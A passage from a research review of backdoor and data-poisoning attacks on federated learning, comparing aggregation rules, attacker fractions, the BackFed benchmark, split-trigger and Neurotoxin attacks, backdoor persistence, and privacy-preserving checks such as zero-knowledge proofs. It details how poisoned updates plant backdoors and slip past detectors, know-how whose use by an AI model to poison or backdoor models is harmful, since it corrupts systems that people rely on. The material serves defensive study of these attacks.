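| Trimmed mean | α²/(1 − 2α)² | 0.016 | 0.56 |
| FABA | α²/(1 − 3α)² | 0.02 | 9 |
| Centred clipping | α | 0.1 | 0.3 |

At 10%, the mean, the trimmed mean and FABA differ so little that the missing constants could matter. At 30%, the mean has a clear advantage. The table gives upper limits, so the robust rules may do better in practice.

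In the experiments, one of ten clients had wrong labels. When each client held a single class, the plain mean was the most accurate aggregation rule for all three models tested: a simple classifier and a small network on MNIST, and an image network on CIFAR-10. The trimmed mean failed on both networks. Every rule was less accurate than training without an attack, as expected, since the corrupt client held the only examples of its class.

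With i.i.d. data, the simple classifier did worse under the plain mean than under the robust rules. With moderately uneven data, FABA and a detector called LFighter worked best for that classifier.

Peng and colleagues also varied how many labels the corrupt client changed and how unevenly a Dirichlet distribution divided the MNIST images. A smaller Dirichlet parameter makes the data more uneven. At 0.01, the plain mean was the best rule however many labels the client changed. At 0.03, it was best unless the client changed all of them. Backdoor experiments often use 0.9, which makes the data far more even, so the mean may not have this advantage there.

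The result applies to only some backdoor attackers. A client that scales up its update to replace the model violates the limit A, and plain averaging has no defence against it. A client that only relabels green cars as birds meets the condition. But the theorem concerns the average loss, and in the *BackFed* tests repeated data poisoning planted backdoors under plain averaging too. An operator would therefore choose the mean mainly for ordinary accuracy.

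### Evidence from outside the updates

The server can't tell an honest client's unusual dialect from an attack by looking at the updates alone, but other data may help. In *Resilient Federated Chain* (García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues, 2026), clients form separate pools, and a coordinator in each pool combines its clients' updates into a candidate model. The network keeps the candidate that scores highest on a public validation set. Coordinators can use robust aggregation rules, and the network can use a score other than accuracy, since some attacks don't reduce accuracy.

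If the validation set contains enough of the dialect, a candidate that has learned it will tend to score higher, while one that has learned an attacker's mistakes will not. If the set contains only the standard language, learning the dialect won't raise the score and may lower it. The protection of unusual clients therefore depends on who assembled the validation set and whether they knew the dialect existed.

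## How strong is a realistic attacker, and how long does the backdoor last?

The experiments described so far gave the attacker between 0.01% and 99% of the clients. Researchers disagree about what share an operator should expect, and the share alone doesn't determine how dangerous an attacker is. A malicious client can act only when the server picks it, and between its turns honest clients train the model, which may gradually remove the backdoor.

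### From corrupt clients to poisoned updates

An attack's strength depends on how many clients the attacker controls, how often the server picks one of them, and how many poisoned updates they deliver in all. If the server picks K clients at random from a very large number, and a fraction α of them is corrupt, the chance that a round includes at least one corrupt client is

1 − (1 − α)^K

An attack that lasts R rounds delivers α × K × R poisoned updates on average. The table gives both figures for R = 300.

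| Corrupt clients | Chance per round, K = 10 | Chance per round, K = 100 | Poisoned updates, K = 10 | Poisoned updates, K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.3 | 3 |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 3 | 30 |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 30 | 300 |
| 10% | 65.1% | 99.997% | 300 | 3,000 |

When more clients are sampled per round (a larger K), malicious clients are selected more often, but each update has less weight in the average. The corrupt share of all updates stays at α. A larger K therefore mainly helps an attacker who can scale an update without limit, because that attacker needs to be selected only once.

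Many experiments skip the random selection of clients. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) puts one malicious client into every round of the attack, for at least 40 rounds. In its word-prediction task, the server received up to 22,000 updates over the whole training, so 40 poisoned ones are about 0.2%. An attacker who controlled 0.2% of the 8,000 clients would have 16. With ten clients chosen at random per round, the server would pick one of the 16 about once in 50 rounds, and 40 poisoned updates would take about 2,000 rounds to arrive. Honest clients would have about 50 rounds to undo each poisoned update before the next one.

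### How many clients could an attacker control?

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that research greatly overestimates the attacker. At the time, leading papers on attacks assumed that up to 25% of clients were corrupt, and papers on defences assumed up to 50%. Google's keyboard had about a billion installations, so corrupting 25% of them would mean corrupting about 250 million phones.

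They consider 0.1% of phones a realistic upper limit for an attacker who only tampers with training data, and 0.01% for one who also manipulates updates. The second limit is lower because manipulating updates requires breaking into the phone's protected software. In a system of a billion phones, the limits would be one million and 100,000 phones.

Shejwalkar and colleagues put the price of a phone at about $25, so an attacker would pay $2.5 million for 100,000 phones and $6.25 billion for 250 million. The attacker could instead rent a network of hacked phones or compromise a component that popular apps use, but would still have to avoid anti-malware software and pay engineers to keep up with changes in the app. With that much access, stealing passwords or committing advertising fraud would be more profitable than poisoning a model. An insider at the app's maker might reach a double-digit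 percentage of the phones, but would probably also control the server, in which case no aggregation rule would help.

These limits are informed guesses based on earlier surveys and a discussion among experts. They also depend on the operator keeping fake accounts out. A sum of $2.5 million is a lot for a prankster, but not for a government or a large competitor.

The limits do not apply to small groups of organisations. If ten hospitals train a model together, one corrupt hospital is 10% of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that manipulated updates are unlikely in such groups because the organisations have contracts with each other and professionally maintained software. That may be true of most hospitals, but one exception is enough to reach 10%.

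### What the tests at small fractions measured

Shejwalkar and colleagues also ran experiments at these fractions and found that defences that need little computation were sufficient. All the experiments tested attacks on general accuracy, not backdoors.

With plain averaging on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.1% when attackers tampered with the data of 0.1% of clients, and to 82.9% when they manipulated the updates of 0.01%. On a dataset of shopping records, manipulated updates lowered accuracy from 85.4% to 76.4%. For handwritten characters, the paper gives the loss from this attack as ten points in the introduction but about two in the results.

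The paper's measure makes plain averaging look better than it is, because it compares the highest accuracy the model reaches in any round, with and without the attack. In the test on characters, the server picked 50 clients in each of 500 rounds, so an attacker with 0.01% of the clients would get two or three turns. Under plain averaging, one turn is enough to ruin the model, as the paper points out. But if that turn comes in round 400, the model has already reached nearly its full accuracy, and the measure records almost no damage.

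The results for robust rules are more convincing. Clipping, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean each kept the loss of accuracy to about one point or less at realistic fractions of corrupt clients, and in most settings even at 1%. Clipping needs far less computation than Multi-Krum, which matters to an operator who combines thousands of updates per round. But in a run of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients corrupt, accuracy fell by up to five points with clipping and not at all with the other two rules.

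The paper also reports the accuracy of the alternatives when there is no attack. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients, the trimmed mean and clipping matched the 86.6% accuracy of plain averaging, and the median reached 84.2%. A method that certifies answers by a vote among several models reached 74.2%, one that certifies them with random noise reached 64.1%, and Krum reached 46.9%. These results give an operator a strong reason to prefer clipping, provided it works against the attack the operator fears.

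In an appendix on related work, Shejwalkar and colleagues note that an attacker can insert a backdoor just by mislabelling examples, even when the server uses a state-of-the-art defence. Mislabelling does almost nothing to lower general accuracy. To do that, an attacker has to change the model's answers on nearly all inputs while nearly all clients are training it to keep them, whereas a backdoor changes only a few answers that honest clients hardly train on.

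Zhang and colleagues clipped updates in every experiment, using the tightest limit that didn't hinder training, and still planted backdoors with between 0.2% and 1% of all updates. These results suggest that clipping isn't enough to stop attacks, yet Zhang and colleagues treat it as a strong defence and cite "Back to the Drawing Board" as evidence that it is enough. Their attacker was guaranteed turns to submit updates, however, and one who had to wait for random selection would find planting a backdoor harder.

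### The BackFed benchmark

In *BackFed*, the server picks malicious clients at random, but they make up 10% of all clients, which is 100 times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues propose for data poisoning. The benchmark runs 14 attacks and 17 defences under the same conditions, because almost every setting differed between earlier papers.

In the CIFAR-10 tests, ten of the 100 clients are malicious and the server picks ten per round. About two-thirds of rounds therefore include at least one malicious client, and the attacker delivers about 300 poisoned updates in 300 rounds. The attack begins after 2,000 rounds of honest training, when the model has converged. After the attack, honest training continues for another 300 rounds to see how long the backdoor lasts. In the repeated attacks, malicious clients poison 20 of the 64 examples in each training batch.

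The researchers also checked the published code of earlier attacks and found errors that made several of them look stronger than they were:

- Most attacks added the trigger after the software had rescaled the image's pixel values. A real attacker can alter only the original image.
- A3FL, an attack that optimises its trigger against the current model, allowed pixel values between −2 and 2 although the valid range was 0 to 1. It became much less effective once the researchers corrected this.
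- 3DFed, an attack designed to evade detectors, miscalculated a distance that the detector DeepSight relies on, so the attack was facing a broken defence.
- Neurotoxin measured its success on the same dataset that it had used to train the backdoor.

According to the version of *BackFed* listed for the ICLR conference in 2026, most of the attacks need so much training time and computation that a server could stop them by setting a deadline for updates. But a deadline would also exclude honest clients with slow phones, and it would not stop an attacker who trains on faster hardware.

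The table gives average attack success rates in per cent at the end of the attack. "Robust learning rate" is a rule that can reverse the change to a parameter, based on the signs of the clients' updates for it.

| Rule | Repeated, fixed pattern: CIFAR-10 | Characters | Repeated, rare inputs: CIFAR-10 | Characters | Single round, scaled: CIFAR-10 | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 58.2 | 65.2 | 46.6 | 91.6 | 99.4 | 87.6 |
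| Median | 59.5 | 26.4 | 50.7 | 88.5 | 49.8 | 0.7 |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6 | 85.6 | 57.3 | 93.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Krum | 5.1 | 0.2 | 32.5 | 96.5 | 75.8 | 0.6 |
| Robust learning rate | 11.3 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

The trimmed mean stopped the scaled attack but made the repeated attacks more successful than under plain averaging. The median weakened the fixed-pattern attack only on handwritten characters, where it also lowered accuracy by about 21 points. Neither rule protects much against an attacker who sends ordinary-looking updates for 300 rounds.

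Part of the gap between these rules and plain averaging may come from the server's learning rate. With the trimmed mean, the fixed-pattern backdoor on CIFAR-10 peaked at 94.6% and stayed above 50% for only 20 rounds after the attack. With the median, it peaked at 90.9% and lasted six rounds. With plain averaging, it peaked at 70.5% but lasted 263 rounds. *BackFed* reports the same pattern for the server's learning rate, with a higher rate letting a backdoor in faster and also removing it faster. The researchers set this rate to 0.1 in the defences that have one. If the median and the trimmed mean ran without it, they took larger steps, and the comparison partly reflects the step size.

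Krum did well against the fixed pattern, despite the earlier evidence against it, but these malicious clients only poisoned their data and did not try to keep their updates close to the centre. In the single-round attack on CIFAR-10, Krum failed because the scaled updates were close to one another and so counted as neighbours.

The robust learning rate is not a usable defence, although it has the best figures in the table. A model trained with it reached only 27.9% accuracy on handwritten characters with no attacker present, compared with 74.8% for plain averaging. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor's success rate also reached 100% in at least one round under every repeated attack, but the average success rates do not show this.

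The detectors did poorly too. Under FLAME, the fixed pattern still had a success rate of 84.2% on CIFAR-10, and only 4.1% of the updates FLAME flagged were malicious. In rounds with any malicious client, about 15% of updates are malicious, so flagging updates at random would have been more accurate. FLAME had done far better in the tests by Abacha and colleagues. BackdoorIndicator, which gives the model a test task meant to expose backdoors, caught nearly all malicious updates in most of the CIFAR-10 tests, but it was flagging almost every update, including 99% of those in rounds without any malicious client.

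Multi-Krum was the best detector on CIFAR-10. More than 80% of the updates it removed were malicious, and it reduced the fixed pattern's success rate to 12.2%. But the researchers gave it the number of malicious updates in each round, which no operator knows. Even with this number, only 26% of the updates it removed in the fixed-pattern test on handwritten characters were malicious.

These results show how well defences work against a strong attacker, but they are weak evidence about an attacker with 0.1% of the clients, who would deliver about three poisoned updates in the same time instead of 300.

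### Splitting the trigger among several attackers

An attacker with several clients can have each train on the complete trigger or on a different piece of it. Xie and colleagues proposed the second method in 2020 and called it a *distributed backdoor attack* (DBA). The trigger consists of four short bars in the corner of an image. Each of four malicious clients adds one bar to its training images, and at test time the attacker uses all four. Xie and colleagues reported that this backdoor was stronger, lasted longer and was harder to detect than one planted by a single client with the complete trigger. DBA has since become a standard test for defences.

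Lian and colleagues point out that the split attack uses a different trigger in each client and also uses four clients instead of one, so the comparison changes two things at once. They examined 19 studies of attacks by several clients and found none that compared a split trigger with a complete one planted by the same number of attackers.

They made this comparison themselves in 875 runs, 20 of which did not finish. In the main experiments, 100 clients held heterogeneous data and the server picked ten per round. One malicious client delivered about 20 poisoned updates in 200 rounds, and four delivered about 80. Adding the three extra malicious clients, all with the complete trigger, raised the attack success rate by 7.5 to 64.6 percentage points on average. The gain of 83.4 points mentioned earlier comes from a later test with 14 attackers. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers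 changed the success rate by −16.5 to +18.5 points.

That smaller range holds only where local training was tuned equally for both kinds of attack. Lian and colleagues had first chosen the amount of training that suited the complete trigger. On small image networks, this was often too little for the model to learn the split trigger, which trailed by up to 56.1 points with the original layout but caught up with more training.

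They also repeated the original scaled attack on CIFAR-10. After 100 honest rounds, the split backdoor kept 8.5 points more of its success than a backdoor from a single attacker who sent one update, so the published advantage is real. But four attackers with the complete trigger kept 22.8 points more than that single attacker, so the advantage came from sending four poisoned updates.

*BackFed* also found the split attack weaker than a fixed pattern when 10% of the clients were malicious in each case. On CIFAR-10 under plain averaging, the split attack's success rate was 37.8%, compared with 58.2% for the fixed pattern. On handwritten characters, the rates were 0.2% and 65.2%. *BackFed* attributes the gap to random client selection, which rarely brings all the pieces together in one round, whereas Xie and colleagues had all the attackers take part at once. The split attack's near-total failure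 on characters also fits the finding about small networks, since that test used a small network.

Splitting can sometimes help. When Lian and colleagues placed the pieces far apart in the image, the split backdoor on CIFAR-10 had a success rate 16.6 points higher than the complete one after 100 honest rounds. With the pieces close together, as in the original attack, its success rate was 9.6 points lower. They planned the test with separated pieces after seeing their main results and ran each configuration only five times, so the result needs independent replication.

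In the experiments, the best single piece typically worked 86% as well as the whole trigger in models trained on four pieces, compared with 19% in models trained on the complete trigger. Split training therefore plants several partly working backdoors rather than one that needs all four pieces. Of 15 papers that used DBA to test a defence or as a comparison for another attack, none checked whether single pieces still worked. Lian and colleagues did check after a repair that reconstructs and removes triggers, and found that the pieces had weakened along with the whole trigger.

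Splitting the trigger didn't help attackers get past aggregation defences. On CIFAR-10, the complete trigger had success rates between 9.4% and 27.7% against Multi-Krum, FLAME and FLTrust, while the split trigger had rates between 3.0% and 8.8%.

### Why backdoors fade

An attack success rate measured during the attack does not show whether the backdoor lasts after the malicious clients stop. Of the 19 studies that Lian and colleagues examined, 12 report no results from a period of training with only honest clients. Operators usually keep training a model before releasing it, so a backdoor that fades quickly may never reach a user.

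A backdoor fades when honest clients overwrite the parameters that encode it, which they can do even if they have no examples of the trigger. Zhang and colleagues add that if the main task also uses one of these parameters, the chance that no honest update has changed it shrinks with each round.

In the running example, the attacker moves a parameter from 2.0 to 2.3. If honest training undoes a share r of the remaining shift in each round, then after t rounds the shift is

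0.3 × (1 − r)^t

With r = 6%, half of it has gone after 11 rounds. With r = 1%, this takes about 69 rounds.

Real backdoors in a word-prediction model faded at similar speeds. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on Reddit posts and planted a backdoor that made it complete sentences about people from certain places with insults. After an ordinary attack, the backdoor's success rate dropped below 50% after 11 rounds of honest training and reached zero after 24. After an attack with Neurotoxin, the rate stayed above 50% for 67 rounds and above zero for more than 170.

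### Why some backdoors last

Honest training changes a few parameters a lot and most of the others very little. Neurotoxin exploits this by putting the backdoor into parameters that honest clients seldom change, so fewer updates overwrite it. The edge-case attacks described earlier rely instead on inputs that honest clients lack. Neurotoxin even allowed a single common word to serve as a trigger, which earlier attacks couldn't do because honest clients kept overwriting the word's embedding.

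The Reddit result is the most favourable that Zhang and colleagues report. Based on ten tasks, they claim more generally that Neurotoxin doubles the time a backdoor lasts.

Later work casts some doubt on how widely this applies. According to *BackFed*, Neurotoxin's durability depends on whether the malicious clients share a dataset. If their data differ, they pick somewhat different parameters, which together include many that honest clients change. Lian and colleagues found that a single attacker with Neurotoxin did no better than one without it. They caution that their version may have been worse than the original because it estimated honest clients' behaviour from the previous change to the shared model. But Zhang and colleagues describe much the same estimate in their own method, so this may not explain the difference.

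A rare trigger can make a backdoor last without any special method. *BackFed* tests model replacement on Reddit posts, with the sentence about pasta from Astoria as the trigger. The attacker controlled 10% of the clients and attacked for 200 rounds. After 200 more rounds of honest training, the success rate was still above 95%. The ordinary backdoor in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues had disappeared after 24 rounds, but its triggers were fairly common words, its updates were clipped, and the attacker sent far fewer of them.

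A backdoor's measured lifespan also depends on how successful it was during the attack. In *BackFed*'s CIFAR-10 tests, the backdoor with rare inputs had a lifespan of zero rounds under plain averaging because it had barely reached the 50% threshold during the attack. On handwritten characters, it reached 94% and lasted 198 rounds, compared with 48 for the fixed pattern.

### Few clients and slow fading

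With clipping, the number of corrupt clients and the speed of fading have to be considered together. As in the earlier one-parameter example, the shift settles where honest training removes as much per round as the corrupt clients add. If the server moves the model by the full average, S is the clipping limit and honest training removes a share r of the shift each round, this happens at about

α × S / r

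An attacker with a tenth as many clients therefore needs a backdoor that fades ten times more slowly.

The earlier word-prediction test had 1,000 clients per round and a clipping limit of 15. Its backdoored models for the pasta sentence were between 0.33 and 1.12 away from the shared model. The table gives the distance at which the shift would settle at the two fading speeds above.

| Corrupt clients | Backdoor fades by 6% per round | Backdoor fades by 1% per round |
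|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.025 | 0.15 |
| 0.1% | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| 1% | 2.5 | 15 |

On this estimate, an attacker with 1% of the clients succeeds whether the backdoor fades quickly or slowly. One with 0.1% succeeds only if it fades slowly, and one with 0.01% fails in both cases. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.01% the realistic limit for manipulated updates, so the estimate supports the view that clipping is enough for large networks of phones.

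The estimate is rough, because it combines numbers from different experiments and assumes that a backdoor's success depends on its distance from the shared model. It is also an average over many rounds. If the server picked only ten clients per round, one malicious update of length 15 would move the model by 1.5, which is farther than any of these backdoors needed. Even an attacker with 0.01% of the clients could then plant a backdoor about once every 1,000 rounds, and each would last a few rounds.

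## Can the server inspect updates that are meant to stay private?

The median, Krum and most detectors require the server to see each client's update separately. But an update can reveal the client's training data, so many federated systems hide individual updates from the server.

Suppose a client trains for one step on a single image. The first layer of its network multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds a constant. The gradient for each weight is the pixel's value times some factor, and the gradient for the constant is that factor. If the gradients are 0.1 and 0.45 for two weights and 0.5 for the constant, the server can divide the first two by the third to get the pixel values, 0.2 and 0.9. Training on many images for several steps mixes this information and makes it harder to recover. Even so, *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) points to attacks that reconstruct sensitive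 data from clients' gradients.

### How secure aggregation works

Suppose one client's update is 3 and another's is 5. The clients agree on a random number that the server doesn't know, say 7. One client adds it and sends 3 + 7 = 10. The other subtracts it and sends 5 − 7 = −2. The server adds the two messages and gets 8, the correct sum.

Real protocols use arithmetic that wraps round at a large number q, as hours do on a clock, and choose each mask at random so that all values are equally likely. A masked update is then equally likely to be any value below q, so it reveals nothing by itself. If a phone loses its connection halfway through, its masks no longer cancel, so the other clients hold pieces of the information needed to reconstruct those masks.

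The sum can still reveal an individual client's update. The client with the update 3 can subtract it from the sum, 8, and learn that the other client's update is 5. A server that colludes with this client can do the same. Protection is therefore better when the sum covers many clients.

The server can compute the average from a sum, but not the median. Clients that send 1, 2 and 9 produce the same sum as clients that send 3, 4 and 5, but the medians are 2 and 4. Bagdasaryan and colleagues raise this objection against all defences that inspect updates. They say it is provably impossible to detect anomalies unless the secure aggregation protocol itself includes the detection, which they consider a difficult open problem. They also object that Krum returns a single client's update, from which the server could partly reconstruct that client's data.

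Secure aggregation also weakens clipping. The server can't shorten an update it doesn't see, so clients have to clip their own updates, and a malicious client can skip this step. In the one-parameter example, the attacker could still send 30.

### Proving that a hidden update is short

Lycklama and colleagues address this problem with *zero-knowledge proofs*, which convince the server that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In their system, RoFL, each client proves that its update is within the length limit:

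1. The client sends a *commitment* to each parameter of its update. The server can't read the number inside a commitment, and the client can't change it later.
2. The client also commits to the square of each parameter and proves that the squares are correct.
3. It proves that each parameter is within the limit and that the sum of the squares is below the square of the limit.
4. The server checks the proofs and combines the commitments into a commitment to the total, which is all it can open.

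Each parameter needs a separate check because the arithmetic wraps around at q. If q were 101, an update with parameters 10 and 1 would have a sum of squares of 101, which wraps to 0 and would pass any limit.

The server learns the sum of the updates and whether each client's update is within the norm limit. It can therefore enforce clipping, but it can't compute a median or check individual updates for suspicious directions.

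The table compares RoFL with ordinary secure aggregation for 48 clients. Each cell gives the factor by which RoFL increases computing time, then the factor for bandwidth. Lycklama and colleagues extrapolated the values marked with an asterisk.

| Task | Parameters | Length limit | Length limit, compressed updates | Limit on each parameter, random checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 19,000 | 63 / 36 | 13 / 10 | 9 / 24 |
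| CIFAR-10, small network | 62,000 | 153 / 37 | 29 / 7 | 21 / 25 |
| CIFAR-10, larger network | 273,000 | 106 / 36* | 10 / 5 | 6 / 24 |
| Shakespeare text | 818,000 | 6 / 37* | not tested | 1.3 / 25 |

The time factor is low for the Shakespeare task because ordinary training already takes almost 15 minutes per round.

Compression reduces the number of values that clients send and prove properties of. It also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10, from 60% to 58% with the small network and from 85% to 82% with the larger one.

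Random checks work only for a limit on each parameter. They can't enforce a length limit, because one unchecked parameter could make the sum of squares wrap round. The server chooses which parameters to check after the client has committed to all of them. If 0.5% of the parameters exceed the limit, a sample of about 3,700 has only a one in 100 million chance of missing them all, however large the model is. An attacker who exceeds the limit in one parameter would usually escape detection, but Lycklama and colleagues think an attack through so few parameters would have to be extremely sophisticated.

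The extra computing and uploading matter most on phones. For a model with 262,000 parameters, proving the length limit took 514 seconds on a weak machine, and the client had to upload 75 MB, or about 290 bytes per parameter instead of four. Proving time and upload size both grow in proportion to the number of parameters, so the image classifier with 2.7 million parameters would need nearly an hour and a half of computing and an upload of about 770 MB per round. At 1 MB per second, the upload alone would take 13 minutes.

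RoFL can't stop backdoors that survive clipping. Lycklama and colleagues tested length limits against one malicious client that took part in every round and adapted its attack to the limit. A suitable limit blocked backdoors on common inputs, such as 7s and green cars, with hardly any loss of accuracy. It was of limited use against backdoors on rare inputs, which is consistent with the edge-case experiments.

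### Later proof systems

A malicious client can also disrupt secure aggregation, for example by using masks that don't cancel. RoFL detects this but has to abandon the round. *EIFFeL* (2021) presents a system that removes malformed updates from the sum and can enforce any check on a hidden update, not just a length limit. With 100 clients and 10% poisoning, the system trained a handwritten-digit model to the same accuracy as without poisoning, and each iteration took 2.4 seconds.

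According to *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025), each client's work in EIFFeL grows with the square of the number of clients, and the server's work grows with the cube. With 1,000 clients instead of 100, each client would do about 100 times as much work and the server about 1,000 times as much.

Armadillo, Ma and colleagues' system, also completes the sum despite disruption, but it enforces only limits on each update's length and on single parameters. Clients send encrypted updates, which the server adds up without decrypting. A second, much smaller secure aggregation then combines the clients' keys so the server can decrypt only the total. This takes three rounds of communication, compared with nine to 13 for an earlier system with 1,000 clients. Each round involves waiting for slow phones, so fewer rounds can save a lot of time. In some settings, Armadillo computed a sum up to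 8.9 times as fast, although each client did about 1.6 times as much computing.

Ma and colleagues guarantee that malicious clients can affect the sum only by choosing false inputs within the allowed range. A backdoored update of ordinary length falls within that range, so the guarantee does not rule it out.

An attacker could also submit several updates from one device. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) suggests preventing this with group signatures, which let the server recognise repeated submissions without identifying the client. The signatures don't stop an attacker who controls many real phones.

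Proofs can also cover an update's direction. In *Efficient Byzantine-Robust and Provably Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024), the server trains a reference model on clean data, much as in FLTrust. Each client then proves that its hidden model is close enough to the reference model in both distance and cosine similarity.

This check has two weaknesses. Clients need the reference model and both thresholds to produce the proof, so an attacker knows exactly which conditions an update must meet. The formula also compares whole models, which are similar because all training starts from the same shared model. For example, the updates (0, 1) and (0, −1) point in opposite directions, but adding each to a shared model of (10, 0) produces two models with a cosine similarity of 0.98. The threshold would have to be very close to 1 to detect the difference.

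### Computing on hidden updates

Several parties can also compute a robust rule together without any of them seeing the updates. In *multi-party computation*, a client splits each number in its update into random pieces, for example 5 into 12 and −7, and gives each party one piece. The parties compute on the pieces and reveal only the result. The updates stay private unless too many parties pool their pieces.

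*SLVR* (2025) uses this method for two checks. The first computes the length of every hidden update and sets the limit at a multiple of the median, so the operator doesn't have to choose a limit without knowing how long honest updates are, as in ordinary secure aggregation. The second measures how each update changes the model's accuracy on other clients' private validation data. A backdoor hardly changes accuracy on ordinary inputs, so this check would probably miss it unless some of those clients hold correctly labelled trigger examples.

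In principle, the parties could compute a median or run Krum in the same way, but Lycklama and colleagues consider the overhead of general-purpose computation prohibitive for these rules.

*Homomorphic encryption* lets a server add encrypted updates without decrypting them, but it prevents the server from inspecting them. Mastour, Haidar and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks in Homomorphically Encrypted Federated Learning*, therefore check the finished model while it is in use instead. They use a small clean dataset to find neurons that are normally almost inactive and to set a threshold for each class. If an input makes these neurons unusually active, the system rejects the model's prediction.

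The method adds no work during training and is compatible with any aggregation rule. In a test where the backdoor succeeded 99% of the time, it detected every poisoned image. That detection rate means little without the share of ordinary images the method rejects, because rejecting every image would also catch every poisoned one. The backdoor also stays in the model, so every user has to run the check. The method may fail if the backdoor uses neurons that ordinary inputs also activate, which is probably why some backdoors survived pruning in the tests by Wu and colleagues.

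### Robust rules on group sums

Applying secure aggregation to small groups of clients takes fewer resources. As in bucketing, the server applies a robust rule to the averages of random groups, but here it learns only each group's sum. Zhu and colleagues propose this in an appendix and prove that the server learns nothing else about the updates, assuming it doesn't collude with any client.

With this approach, the server can use the median, filtering or any other rule that works on a list of updates. It needs no proofs, so it should add little overhead to ordinary secure aggregation. Larger groups protect privacy better, but they are also more likely to contain a corrupt client. The table gives the expected share of groups with at least one corrupt client.

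| Corrupt clients | Groups of 2 | Groups of 5 | Groups of 10 | Groups of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 39.5% |
| 10% | 19.0% | 41.0% | 65.1% | 99.5% |

The median of the group averages is safe only while fewer than half of the groups contain a corrupt client. An operator who expects 0.1% of phones to be corrupt can use groups of 50, but ten hospitals with one corrupt member could form groups of only two or three. In a group of two, a hospital that learns the group's sum can work out the other hospital's update.

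Changing the groups in every round may also reveal individual updates. Suppose three clients each send the same update every round, and the server sees the sum for a different pair in each of three rounds. If the sums are 8, 10 and 12, the updates must be 3, 5 and 7. Real updates change between rounds, so the server could only estimate them. The proof by Zhu and colleagues doesn't rule out such estimates, because it covers only what the server learns beyond the sums.

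Grouping improves the theoretical error rate of filtering, but in experiments by Zhu and colleagues, filtering grouped updates worked less well than filtering individual ones. Grouping updates for privacy may therefore reduce robustness to some extent, even when few groups are corrupt.

### Protected hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner can't read. Clients can check which program is running there and send it encrypted updates. The program decrypts the updates, applies the median, Krum or a detector, and releases only the new shared model.

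This method permits any robust rule without computation-heavy proofs for each parameter. But clients have to trust the hardware's manufacturer, and an operator might still infer some data from the program's running time or pattern of memory use. Privacy also depends on the rule. If the program uses Krum, the new model reveals one client's update even when the hardware works perfectly.

### A limit on privacy, robustness and accuracy

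Secure aggregation hides individual updates but doesn't limit what the sum reveals. Differential privacy does set such a limit, at the cost of added noise. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, prove that if clients protect their data from the server in this way, robustness becomes more expensive. Apart from constants and logarithms, the error of any method is at least

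d/(ε²Nn²) + α/(ε²n²) + αζ²

The error is how far the honest clients' average loss is above its minimum. N is the number of clients, n the number of data points per client, d the number of parameters, α the fraction of clients that are corrupt, and ζ² the disagreement between honest clients. A smaller ε means stronger privacy.

To hide any single data point, a client has to add noise with a variance of roughly 1/(ε²n²) to each parameter. Averaging over N clients divides this variance by N, and summing over d parameters gives the term d/(ε²Nn²). The noise also spreads out the honest updates, so corrupt clients can hide larger changes among them, which adds α/(ε²n²). The term αζ² is the earlier limit for heterogeneous data, which applies even without privacy.

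With ten times as much data per client, the two terms that contain ε fall to a hundredth, while αζ² stays the same.

The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The server follows the protocol but tries to learn about clients' data from what they send.
- Differential privacy protects each data point, not a client's whole dataset, and covers everything the client sends during training.
- Fewer than half of the clients are corrupt.
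- The loss is the squared distance to the data points, so the task is to estimate an average.
- ε is at most 1/(4√(2N ln(n + 1))). For 100 clients with 10,000 data points each, this is about 0.006, which is very strict. Allouah and colleagues say that a different proof would remove this condition but give a somewhat weaker bound.

The extra error from combining privacy with robustness can be small. The ratio of α/(ε²n²) to d/(ε²Nn²) is αN/d, the number of corrupt clients divided by the number of parameters. With ten corrupt clients and 2.7 million parameters, the ratio is 1 to 270,000.

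Common robust rules have weaker guarantees. For the median and the geometric median, the known upper bound on the extra error is larger by a factor of d, so with ten corrupt clients the bound is ten times the error from privacy alone.

Allouah and colleagues match their lower bound, up to logarithmic factors, with a rule called SMEA. If f of the N clients are corrupt, SMEA examines every set of N − f updates and averages the set with the smallest variance along its most variable direction. With 100 clients, ten of them corrupt, it would have to examine about 17 trillion sets, which is impractical.

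Zhu and colleagues use a different definition of privacy, so their claim to achieve robustness and privacy together doesn't contradict this result. Their server learns exact group sums, so clients don't need to add noise, and nothing limits what those sums or the finished model reveal about a data point. The limit that Allouah and colleagues proved applies when the sums must be private too.

The conflict also depends on whom the clients want to keep their data from. Allouah and colleagues cite work showing that privacy and robustness help each other if clients trust the server and only the published model has to be private. In that case, the server can inspect and clip the updates before adding noise.

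### What operators use

Ma and colleagues write that industry has consistently relied on a single server. An organisation that runs several servers itself has to isolate them from one another, which they consider rarely realistic. Using outside servers adds engineering work and operational risks. Companies told Lycklama and colleagues that they had struggled to deploy systems with several independent servers, even when an outside non-profit ran one of them.

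Multi-party computation across independent servers is therefore a poor fit for most current systems. Proofs, group sums and protected hardware all work with a single server, but it is unclear from these accounts whether services such as Google's keyboard use them. If an operator combines secure aggregation with clipping on the phone and doesn't require proof of the clipping, only the phone's software enforces the limit on an update's size.

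## What if poisoned data is spread across most clients?

The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all rely on most clients being clean. That condition can fail even if no client is malicious. Honest clients may collect their training data from the same contaminated sources, so that each has a little poisoned data and no update stands out.

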